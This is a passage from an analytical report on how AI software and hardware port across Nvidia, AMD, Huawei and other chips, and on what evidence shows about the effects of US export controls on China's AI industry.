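PyTorch uses Nvidia's label, "cuda", for AMD's GPUs too, so a lot of code written for Nvidia's GPUs runs on AMD's unchanged. Huawei's back end uses the label "npu", which developers have to put in their code. If the chip maker hasn't registered a function for an operation, the program stops or runs that step on the CPU.

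JAX instead converts the model into StableHLO, a standard set of operations, and passes it to the chip maker's plug-in, which usually contains a version of the XLA compiler. Google developed XLA, but AMD, Amazon, Intel and Nvidia also take part in OpenXLA, the open project that now maintains it. The compiler saves developers from writing many kernels, but its bugs can be hard to find, as the faults Anthropic encountered on TPUs showed.

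Even one missing operation can slow a service. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that the company's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data. If Meta's own MTIA chip can't run one of them, separate CPU servers may have to prepare the data. For one model, this added 10–20 milliseconds of network delay to a service that has to answer within 100 milliseconds.

### Kernels

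Triton is an open-source language for writing one kernel that runs on chips from several makers. The programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and the compiler manages the individual threads, which a CUDA programmer would control directly. The compiler first turns the code into a form that suits any chip, then into one for a particular maker's hardware, and finally into that chip's instructions. Meta compiles Triton for Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. It has more than 8,000 Triton kernels, which is more than it has in CUDA.

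In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues at IBM compared the speed of their portable Triton kernel with that of FlashAttention-3, part of a hand-tuned library of more than 70,000 lines. They ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights for one user. On an Nvidia H100, their first version reached only 19.7% of FlashAttention's speed, partly because it gave each sequence a single small program during decode, which left most of the GPU idle. Splitting long sequences among several programs more than halved the total time for the longest answers. With further changes, the kernel reached 98.6–105.9% of FlashAttention's speed.

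The same kernel also ran on AMD's MI300, but the team found no competitive hand-tuned kernel to compare it with. In *HipKittens*, Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) ran tests on newer AMD chips, using the kernel library they developed at Stanford and AMD as the point of comparison. The AMD percentages below come from the speed-ups they report.

| Chip | Triton kernel | Compared with | Triton's relative speed |
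|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Attention, first version | FlashAttention-3 | 19.7% |
| Nvidia H100 | Attention, final version | FlashAttention-3 | 98.6–105.9% |
| AMD MI325X and MI355X | Attention | HipKittens | 22–83% |
| AMD MI325X and MI355X | Matrix multiplication | HipKittens | 33–77% |

The researchers had more reason to tune HipKittens than the Triton kernels, so more work on Triton might narrow the gap on AMD. But the results show that portable code can lose almost no speed on one make of chip and a lot on another. Hand-written code can also be slow. AMD's library of hand-written kernels reached only 30% of the best speed on the MI355X for one attention operation used in training, because a few experts can't tune every case.

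### Why a common interface does not give equal speed

HipKittens has much the same commands as an earlier library for Nvidia GPUs, but the researchers had to implement them differently. Fast Nvidia kernels often use some groups of threads to fetch data and others to calculate. The fetching groups can give up most of their registers, the chip's fastest storage, to the calculating groups. AMD's hardware divides registers equally among all groups, so the fetching groups hold registers they barely need and the calculating groups have to work on smaller blocks of data.

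Small blocks need more data for the same amount of arithmetic. At each step of a matrix multiplication, a block of a × b results needs a + b new numbers:

multiplications per number fetched = (a × b) ÷ (a + b)

Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues measured the effect on an MI355X.

| Block size | Groups that only fetch data | Multiplications per number fetched | Speed in teraFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 256 | 4 | 85 | 893 |
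| 192 × 256 | 4 | 110 | 1,278 |
| 192 × 256 | None | 110 | 1,281 |
| 256 × 256 | None | 128 | 1,610 |

With blocks of 192 × 256, the AMD chip was equally fast with and without fetching groups, so the difference in speed came from the block size. Nvidia's own library reached 1,570 teraFLOPS on a B200 with fetching groups. The AMD chip was therefore slightly faster than Nvidia's with its own method, but about 20% slower with Nvidia's method.

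Speed also depends on the order of the work. The MI355X spreads its processors over eight dies, each with its own cache, while the B200 has two dies. For one large multiplication on the MI355X, assigning neighbouring blocks to the same die raised the speed from 900 to 1,068 teraFLOPS.

A compiler could choose the best method for each chip, but someone has to build in a way to choose. IBM's portable kernel picks its block sizes with a few simple rules, some of which check whether the GPU comes from Nvidia or AMD. An automatic search can find good settings, but Ringlein and colleagues report that a thorough search for an earlier attention kernel took nearly 24 hours per GPU type.

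CUDA programs often need a new structure to run efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of scientific computing on these chips, matches each part of a CUDA matrix multiplication with a rough equivalent on Ascend. However, the Ascend programmer has to control more of the movement of data between memories, so translating the code line by line is often not enough.

### Serving software

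vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, separates the work that is the same on every chip from the work that isn't. It schedules requests and keeps track of the KV cache in the same way everywhere. It leaves most layers of the model to PyTorch's compiler, and calls a separate attention kernel for each kind of hardware. A chip maker can add its hardware through a plug-in, which tells vLLM how to start the chip and which attention kernel and communication library to use. Huawei maintains one for Ascend.

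vLLM also runs on AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Inferentia, and it uses IBM's Triton kernel by default on AMD. An operator can therefore keep the same commands and much of the same monitoring when it changes chips. It still has to check the answers and tune the service.

A kernel that calculates quickly can still be slow inside a server because it takes time to start. In IBM's tests, starting a Triton kernel took 100–300 microseconds, longer than the calculation for sequences below about 1,000 tokens. vLLM can avoid this delay by recording a series of kernel starts and replaying it. But a recording fixes the number of programs that start, which is wasteful when requests vary in length, so the IBM team redesigned its kernel to always start the same number. Together with tuned settings, this made the service up to twice as fast on AMD's MI300, but only about 6% faster for the longest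 answers on the H100.

### AI-written kernels

If porting mainly means rewriting kernels, AI coding tools could make it much less work. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one kind of chip. At that rate, one person would need 8 to 31 years to cover 200 operations for each new chip, although many of them wouldn't need careful tuning.

Meta's KernelEvolve system automates the work with a language model. The model writes several versions of a kernel, and the system compiles each one, checks its results and measures its speed. The model then uses this information to write better versions. Language models' training data contains little or no code for MTIA, so the system also gives the model documentation on the chip.

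The system produced correct kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA hardware, or 480 combinations. Meta reports that the system cut development time from weeks to hours. For one operation in an advertising model, the new kernel was 1.62 times as fast as a well-optimised PyTorch version on the H100, 1.06 times on AMD's MI350 and 4.71 times on MTIA. The gain on MTIA was probably so large because the chip had little tuned code before. The kernels are specialised for particular data sizes. On the H100, the same kernel ran at about half PyTorch's speed for one size that Meta had not tuned it for, so Meta keeps the ordinary versions as a fallback.

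A language model does much worse without such a system. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested translation from PyTorch into HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote code that compiled in 75.5% of cases but gave correct results in only 24.0%. A much smaller model trained on AMD examples gave correct results in 34.0%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do much better. *NKI-Agent* (2026) describes 6,000 tasks for training a model to write kernels for Amazon's chips, whose design existing CUDA tools don't address.

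Cheaper porting would help small developers most. In the earlier example, porting was too expensive for a developer that needed only 2,000 chips. If AI tools cut the cost from $100 million to $10 million, porting would add only $5,000 a chip to the other supplier's price of $50,000. The incumbent could charge this developer no more than about $55,000 a chip, instead of $70,000. Faster porting would also make it safer to delay porting until supplies were cut off, provided the other supplier still had chips to sell. But correct kernels are only one part of qualification, and a buyer would still need to run long tests on many chips.

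### Links between chips

Even when software is portable, the links between accelerators differ by maker, so a buyer that changes accelerators often has to replace the switches and cables in its scale-up domain too. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Specification | Who controls it | What is public | What is shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink and NVLink Fusion | Nvidia | Nvidia licenses the technology to partners | NVLink in Nvidia's racks; Amazon plans to support Fusion in Trainium4 |
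| UALink | A consortium that includes AMD, Intel and other companies | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 | AMD's MI455X platform carries UALink over Ethernet; chips for native UALink were due on sale in 2027 |
| ESUN, for Ethernet inside a scale-up domain | The Open Compute Project, an industry body | An effort launched in October 2025 | Ethernet hardware exists, but the standard is still developing |
| Ultra Ethernet, mainly for links between racks | An industry consortium | Version 1.0, from June 2025 | Some network cards and switches |
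| UnifiedBus | Huawei | Version 2.0, from September 2025 | Huawei's own systems |

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others started UALink in 2024 as an open alternative to NVLink. Version 1.0 allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one domain. ServerNews' *Интерконнект UALink дорос до версии 2.0* reports that no hardware for version 1.0 existed when the consortium approved version 2.0 a year later. The consortium's chair did not expect UALink to match Nvidia's technology until version 3.0.

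Native UALink may not last that long. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) reports that Marvell has stopped developing dedicated UALink switches because its main customers chose Ethernet. Marvell will still support UALink's protocol over Ethernet, so buyers can choose from a much wider range of switches and cables, but this probably adds some delay and overhead.

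AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft support ESUN, as does Nvidia. It would standardise how Ethernet moves data quickly and reliably between accelerators, but it wouldn't require them to use the same protocol for reading each other's memory. Chips from different makers could therefore use the same switches and still be unable to work together in one scale-up domain.

PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards, is another option for chips without a fast link of their own. In May, Astera Labs (2026) announced a 320-lane PCIe switch and described it as "shipping today". But Tom's Hardware's *Astera Labs showcases 320-lane PCIe 6.0 switch for vendor-agnostic scaling* (2026) reports that customers were only receiving samples and that volume production would begin in the second half of the year. One switch can connect 80 accelerators with four lanes each, which gives each about 32 gigabytes per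 second, compared with 900 for a GPU in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. PCIe is much easier to use with chips from different makers, but it is far too slow to replace NVLink for the most demanding jobs.

Accelerators from different makers can already share a network between racks, as the HetCCL experiments showed. Ultra Ethernet reduces congestion on this network by letting parts of a message take different routes and arrive out of order.

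UnifiedBus is Huawei's attempt to use one protocol inside servers, between servers and between racks. *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, an essay by leonliao that is sympathetic to the company, describes the aim as making a large cluster behave like one machine. The largest system still has several levels. Epoch AI describes eight groups of 1,024 chips, with each group split into 16 racks of 64 chips. Huawei doesn't publish how fast one half of the system can send data to the other, so outsiders can't tell how much the levels slow the system down.

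### Why suppliers resist standards or try to control them

A supplier whose own interface leads the market has little reason to help customers switch. In 2024 Nvidia's licence for CUDA barred developers from decompiling the software's output to translate it for other makers' chips. Developers could still rewrite their original code, but the licence ruled out one of the quicker ways to switch.

A supplier can also open an interface and keep control of it. NVLink Fusion lets other companies connect their own accelerators to Nvidia's network. The buyer can then replace Nvidia's GPUs but still depends on its link technology, and Nvidia decides who may use that technology. This could be a good bargain for a small chip designer that can't afford to develop a fast link, although Nvidia gets a share of the sale.

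An open network can depend on Nvidia too. Upscale AI (2026) promised an "open, interoperable" network for several makes of accelerator, based on Nvidia's Ethernet switch chips. Kerner (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Upscale takes on AI networking silos with Token Fabric*, reports that the company now combines this equipment with its own scale-up chips. Such products may well give buyers better compatibility, but buyers would still depend on Nvidia unless the same network also worked with another company's switches.

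### Racks and power

An accelerator also has to fit into the data centre. The Open Compute Project publishes rack designs that any manufacturer can use, and Nvidia contributed parts of its NVL72 design in 2024. AMD based its Helios rack on a wider design from Meta. These standards make it easier to buy the same rack from several manufacturers, but they don't make Nvidia's and AMD's racks interchangeable.

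Huawei's racks differ more from Nvidia's. Nvidia's rack uses about 140 kilowatts, while each rack in Huawei's CloudMatrix averages about 34, so one megawatt would supply about seven Nvidia racks or 29 of Huawei's. An operator replacing Nvidia racks with Huawei's system may run out of floor space, and one switching the other way may be unable to cool the new racks. Huawei's Atlas 950, a system of 8,192 chips, needs 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres, according to leonliao.

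### One software layer for many Chinese chips

A common software layer could save Chinese developers a lot of work, because each program and each make of chip would need to be adapted to it only once. Five programs and ten makes of chip would then need 15 adaptations instead of up to 50.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence leads FlagOS, an open-source project that follows this approach. It includes a library of kernels written in Triton, a version of the Triton compiler for many Chinese chips, and software for training and communication. Some of HetCCL's developers work at the academy, and HetCCL supports chips from eight makers through PyTorch. Since FlagOS relies heavily on Triton, it could have the same weakness as the portable kernels on AMD, which ran correctly but often left much of the chip's speed unused.

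Other projects are at an earlier stage or have narrower results. *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) describes a plan for a common layer that would let programs move between chips without code changes. *Safactory* (2026) reports that DeepLink, another Chinese software layer, increased inference throughput by 50%. Its developers measured this only on Ascend hardware, so the result doesn't show how well workloads move to another manufacturer's chips.

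Huawei is instead opening its own software, CANN. It announced the plan in August 2025 and in September set a year-end deadline. It promised to release most of CANN as open source, but to open only the interfaces of the compiler. Outside developers could then correct or replace Huawei's kernels, but would still depend on the company for the compiler. Opening CANN makes Ascend chips easier to use, but doesn't make a program written for Ascend run on a Cambricon chip.

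### Common interfaces or separate stacks

Chips from all countries could end up sharing most of their interfaces. PyTorch, Triton and vLLM already run on American and Chinese hardware, and Huawei's Ascend 950 supports Nvidia's style of programming. AI-written kernels could also help, because chip makers would need fewer experts to support the same software.

The other outcome is separate American and Chinese stacks, each more uniform internally. Export controls encourage this by pushing Chinese developers towards Ascend. Epoch AI expects that these developers could expose faults in CANN, help Huawei fix them and influence its next chips, as leading developers have done for Nvidia. Washington's warning about Ascend also discourages developers elsewhere from using it. Chinese buyers might then find it easier to switch between domestic chips but harder to return to Nvidia.

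So far, there is little evidence of a uniform stack among either American or Chinese suppliers. American suppliers still disagree about how to link chips, and Chinese chip makers have competing software. Cambricon or Alibaba would take a risk by adopting UnifiedBus, since Huawei controls it and sells competing chips. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

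Over the next few years, chips from different makers will most likely share high-level software but keep separate hardware designs. That would be enough for many inference services, which can run each copy of a model on one make of chip. A developer training a large model would gain less, because training depends much more on fast kernels and links between chips. The developer could keep most of its model code when it changed chips, but would still need months of testing and a different network.

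## Evidence on what export controls have changed

Export controls may be limiting the computing power Chinese developers can use, as Washington intended. If they also push those developers towards Ascend chips, they may be helping to build the industry that replaces Nvidia. The controls can do both because they affect several outcomes, and the evidence for each outcome is of a different kind.

| Outcome | What has probably happened | Main evidence |
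|---|---|---|
| Computing power available in China | Chinese developers have much less than they would buy freely | Supply estimates and developers' complaints |
| Chinese models | They trail the best American models by months, but the gap in test scores has narrowed since 2023 | Before-and-after comparisons |
| China's chip industry | Its sales and research have grown, but it lacks equipment and memory | Market shares and studies of individual firms |
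| US suppliers' revenue | Suppliers that lost Chinese customers have suffered, though Nvidia has many other buyers | Studies with comparison groups, and company accounts |

The Internet Governance Project (2026), an American research group critical of the export controls, says the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

### The case that the controls bind

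Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese developers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. The Asia Society reports that Chinese AI executives see computing power as the only thing holding them back globally. Companies don't usually publicize their weaknesses, so these statements are fairly convincing, although executives may hope to persuade Beijing to let in more foreign chips.

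Chinese companies could also be short of chips because they lack money. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't buy enough chips. That may be true of Alibaba, but a start-up with little capital would be short of chips even without export controls.

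The Council expects the hardware gap to grow. In late 2025 it calculated that the best American chip had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's best, and that published plans implied a 17-fold gap by the second half of 2027. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reached a similar conclusion about the rest of the decade but found that the gap had so far narrowed, from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. The two analyses differ partly because Blablová and Rahman used Nvidia's B200, while the Council looked ahead to chips that Nvidia and Huawei had only announced.

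Blablová and Rahman concede that Chinese developers can train frontier models on domestic chips, though at a higher cost. The Council concedes that China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which could partly make up for its shortage of chips.

This side has the most trouble explaining how good Chinese models have become. *Where Are They Now*, a newsletter article, cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, concludes that three years of controls did not create a lasting gap.

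But test scores can converge just because they have a maximum. If an American model improves from 80% to 97% on a test while a Chinese one improves from 50% to 94%, the gap falls from 30 points to 3, but a harder test might still show a clear gap. The comparison also leaves out the models that Chinese developers would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, which might have matched or overtaken American ones.

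The controls were also always looser in practice than on paper. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented and smuggled chips together provided nearly half of China's AI computing power in 2026. Good Chinese models may therefore be evidence that the controls had gaps rather than that computing power is unimportant.

### The case that the controls build the substitute

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that Nvidia had lost much of its Chinese market because of them, while its Chinese competitors had gained determination and government support. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI that year, argued that selling China less advanced American chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology and deny Huawei revenue from them.

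If this argument is right, Chinese suppliers should gain market share under the controls and keep much of it when the US relaxes them.

According to Chan, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese companies had 41%, about half of which was Huawei's. This comparison can't separate the effect of US controls from that of Chinese policy. China founded SMIC in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Chan nevertheless thinks that the US restrictions on Huawei and the controls of 2022 and 2023 made self-sufficiency a much higher priority for China.

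US controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many it can supply. Chinese foundries can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. They have to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Chan reports that the foundries still aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one or two years.

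While memory and factory capacity limit Huawei's production, allowing more Nvidia chips into China probably won't reduce Huawei's sales much. Suppose Chinese companies want computing power equal to 4 million H100s and domestic makers can supply 1 million. Importing another 2 million would still leave unmet demand for 1 million, so the domestic makers could sell everything they made. Imports would start to displace their sales only above 3 million. Even below that level, imports may lower Huawei's prices and discourage developers from improving its software.

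Chinese analysts also expect substitution, but more cautiously than Huang. In Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said in November 2026 that a long halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many inference tasks. But the industry expert Xiang Ligang thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", and named advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck.

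Nvidia and a Chinese state newspaper both have an interest in portraying the controls as futile, but their argument is partly compatible with the Council's. Chinese chip makers can grow quickly because of the controls and still produce far less computing power than their customers would have imported.

### What the econometric studies measure

A before-and-after comparison attributes everything that changed to the controls. Economists try to avoid this by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones:

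effect = change in affected firms − change in similar unaffected firms

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used this method to study the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The study compared 149 listed Chinese firms with unlisted firms from the same industries, using financial data from 2012 to 2024. It gave more weight to unlisted firms that resembled the listed ones before the listing.

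They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, compared with what the firms would otherwise have had. If similar firms' revenue grew from 100 to 150, for example, a 58% reduction would leave a listed firm with 63. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the researchers conclude that it makes firms smaller but doesn't usually drive them out of business.

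That last conclusion is weaker than it looks. The sample includes only firms with at least three years of data after their listing, so it leaves out firms that closed soon afterwards and any listed in 2023 or 2024. Only about 12% of listed Chinese firms had enough data, and some may have moved business to new companies that the researchers couldn't observe. The average listed firm in the study had about 640 employees, far fewer than Alibaba or Tencent, and the Entity List covers nearly all American goods, not just AI chips. The 58% figure is therefore evidence that losing American suppliers can hurt a firm a great deal, but it isn't an estimate of how the chip controls affected AI developers.

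The main study of American suppliers is *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It matches the dates on which the US put 732 Chinese organisations on three export-control lists, including the Entity List, with records of who supplied whom. It then compares American firms that supplied listed customers with other firms of similar size in the same industry.

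Affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than expected, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar firms, though investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the US or in allied countries. They also cut ties with some Chinese customers that were not on the lists, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass on restricted goods.

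The listed Chinese firms found new suppliers in China, and foreign suppliers outside the controls earned more. This fits the large revenue losses in Albertson and colleagues' study if the new suppliers charged more or sold worse products.

Crosignani and colleagues measured what happened after the US listed particular customers, and their sample ends soon after the controls of October 2022 began. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, nevertheless attributes the American losses to those controls. The result from Crosignani and colleagues also may not apply to Nvidia, which has had more buyers than chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from another Washington think tank, addresses losses across the American chip industry more directly, but its estimates come from a model built on assumptions, not from observed losses.

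Economists disagree about how export controls affect innovation. Albertson and colleagues review several studies in which firms listed under the controls spent more on research and filed more patents, although more patents don't necessarily mean better chips. The same review describes a 2007 US rule that led affected Chinese firms to raise research spending by about 50%. Other economists have found that listing reduces both the number and the quality of patents, and in one analysis the whole decline came from firms that had worked with American partners. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is sceptical of export controls, cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence of harm to innovation, but a study that small could easily miss moderate harm.

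*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying AI developers. It counts how often people copied open language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, around four US policy announcements from 2022 to 2024. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group the paper associates with China and by 0.012 in the American group, a difference of about one extra copy a week for every eight projects.

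The researchers used the time of day to infer which country activity came from, assigning activity up to hour 17 to China. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records usually are, that group also includes the European working day and the American morning. One of the four announcements was the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip production. Another, in December 2024, came less than five weeks before DeepSeek released V3, and that release alone could have increased interest in open models. The study shows that the increase was associated with US policy, as its authors acknowledge, but not that the controls caused it.

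Jin and colleagues also found that China published more papers on efficient AI relative to the US after the 2022 controls. But they compared numbers of papers rather than shares, so the difference could grow just because China's total output of AI papers grew more. If each country publishes 1,000 AI papers and 10% are about efficiency, both have 100 efficiency papers. If China later publishes 3,000 and the US 2,000, with the share still at 10%, China has 100 more efficiency papers than the US.

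Evidence on model quality is weaker still. A conference summary, *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, reports that benchmark results improved after each phase of restrictions on Nvidia's GPUs. Scores were rising everywhere in those years, so this alone is weak evidence about the restrictions' effect. None of these studies estimates how much the chip controls changed China's computing power or the quality of its models. Such an estimate would be difficult because the controls applied to all Chinese developers at once, leaving no unrestricted ones for comparison.

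### The H20 cut-off of 2025

The US freeze on H20 sales to China between April and July 2025 might serve as a natural experiment on what happens when a supply of chips disappears and returns.

Three months was too short a test, however, because Chinese companies already had large stocks of H20s and a developer could wait. Designing a new chip or moving a large model to Ascend usually takes much longer. Demand for chips to run DeepSeek's models had also jumped early in the year, and the US had restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a few months earlier. A rise in orders for Huawei's chips that spring could have come from any of these changes.

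Weak H20 sales after the chip returned to China also can't show whether buyers had come to prefer domestic chips, because the Chinese government was discouraging H20 purchases.

The clearest effect was on Nvidia's accounts. Blablová and Rahman report that Huang warned President Trump of a $5.5 billion loss, and Nvidia later recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. A ban costs much less when the supplier has time to change its production. Two H200s need about as much memory as one B300 (141 gigabytes each, compared with 288). If an H200 sells for $25,000 and a B300 for $50,000, a chipmaker that is short of memory loses almost no revenue by making B300s for American customers instead. But it loses Chinese developers' loyalty to its software, which may matter more in the long run.

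### China's refusal of the H200

The Council on Foreign Relations thought China's resistance to the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Council warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

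But China reportedly blocked H200s in January, and Nvidia had delivered none by May. If the earlier refusal was a tactic, the H200, a much better chip, wasn't enough to end it. China may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or trying to protect demand for domestic ones. The second explanation fits its order that state-funded data centres use Chinese chips.

Other factors discouraged purchases of the H200. US licences came with strict conditions, and Nvidia wanted payment in advance. Huawei was introducing the Ascend 950PR for inference. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, so they lost less by refusing the H200 than they would have if imports had been their only source.

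The episode does show that the US no longer decides alone how many American chips China gets. If Washington licenses 900,000 chips and Beijing admits 100,000, Chinese buyers get 100,000, and licensing more would not raise that number. Anyone who uses 2026 imports to measure the effect of US controls will therefore attribute some of the effect of Beijing's restrictions to Washington.

### First effects of the remote-access rule

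The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is too recent for any estimate of its effect. Existing services have until February to get a licence, so many Chinese tenants may still be using the same chips as before.

The first visible reactions came from data-centre operators. One day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company, gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. A person familiar with the matter said that Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips, but the company did not explain its decision.

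Some operators had already written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if US rules changed. People in the industry told the Journal that operators might have to lower prices to attract new tenants. Others expected some small companies with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China instead. If that happens, the rule will reduce legal renting more than it reduces China's computing power.

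Much else changed in the same month. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, and its cloud partners faced a quota for non-Chinese customers. Huang left the company and returned 11 days later. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. The US was also increasing its export-control officers at embassies from eight worldwide in 2025 to a planned 20 by the end of 2026.

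Global Times cites a CNBC report that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen through 2027. CNBC attributed this both to tighter access to Nvidia's chips and to efforts to stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

### Did scarcity produce efficient models?

Many people credit the controls with forcing Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. Chan says efficiency is central to their research "largely out of necessity". At least one model's developers have linked a particular design choice to a particular restriction.

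DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose links are slower than the H100's. Its engineers said they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the links were too slow for it. They also limited each token's eight experts to at most four servers. The token therefore crosses the slower network between servers at most four times instead of eight, and the faster links inside each server carry it to the individual experts. These workarounds match the restriction closely, so the claim that scarcity shaped V3 is convincing.

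Developers with unrestricted access to chips also use most of the main methods behind efficient Chinese models, so the models' efficiency doesn't show that scarcity created those methods.

| Method | Chinese example | Use by developers without the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeek-V3 | Google researchers published a large language model of this kind in 2017; Gemini 2.5 also uses it |
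| Shorter number formats | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, with 4-bit weights | OpenAI's gpt-oss has 4-bit weights, and American chip makers are adding faster 4-bit arithmetic |
| Cheaper attention for long texts | DeepSeek Sparse Attention | gpt-oss limits some of its layers to nearby tokens |
| Limiting each token to four servers | DeepSeek-V3 | Less useful when the links are faster |

The controls probably changed which methods Chinese developers worked on hardest, and some details of how they used those methods. But American companies also want cheaper models, because they pay for the computing power used to answer each request, and a Chinese start-up with little money would have wanted them even without the controls. Comparing Chinese developers with similarly funded ones in unrestricted countries would help separate the effect of the controls from the effect of limited money.

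The claim is also sometimes confused with the separate claim that efficiency makes controls useless. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which ran on H20s, shows how efficiency gains have eroded the American advantage. But the H20 was legal to export at the time. At the same utilisation, it takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, so Tencent could work around the limit on each chip partly by using more chips. Hunyuan-Large is therefore evidence about the limit the US chose as much as about Tencent's methods.

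Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (text or other material that a model generates for training), but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Distillation may also have helped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large campaigns to copy their models' abilities this way, and Anthropic attributed some to Chinese laboratories. Chan considers the campaigns serious but doubts that they explain most of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published real innovations. As far as distillation explains this progress, Chinese developers saved computing power by relying on models that others had trained with far more of it.

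### How a second source changes a control

A second source limits how much a restricted buyer can lose. If US chips disappeared completely, Chinese developers could still use whatever domestic makers supplied:

minimum computing power = number of domestic chips × relative speed × relative software efficiency

Huawei's estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026 average 0.59 of an H100 each. If they reached an MFU of 30% in training where Nvidia's chips reached 45%, together they would do the work of about 590,000 H100s. This figure is generous because half of the chips are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training.

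Now suppose that China also imports a million H100s a year and the US bans them.

| Domestic supply | Before the ban | After the ban | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 590,000, unchanged by the ban | 1,590,000 | 590,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 590,000, rising by half because of the ban | 1,590,000 | 885,000 | 705,000 |

With a second source, the ban no longer stops all work, but it still removes a million H100s' worth of computing power unless domestic production rises in response. Whether the controls defeat themselves therefore depends on how much more Huawei makes because of them, and how soon, rather than on its total output. Because HBM is so scarce, this increase is likely to be small at first and could grow a great deal over several years.

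Developers also have to share the national total. Split equally among five companies, the equivalent of 590,000 H100s would give each 118,000, many of which it would need for inference. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 suggests that such a company could still train a large model, though probably not on the scale of the biggest American runs.

A chip also counts toward this minimum only once the developer's software runs on it. A company that has used only Nvidia chips would have almost no usable substitute on the first day of a ban, even if it owned many Ascend chips. A sudden ban therefore does the most damage in its first months. If the US threatens a ban for years beforehand, buyers have time to port their models and stockpile chips.
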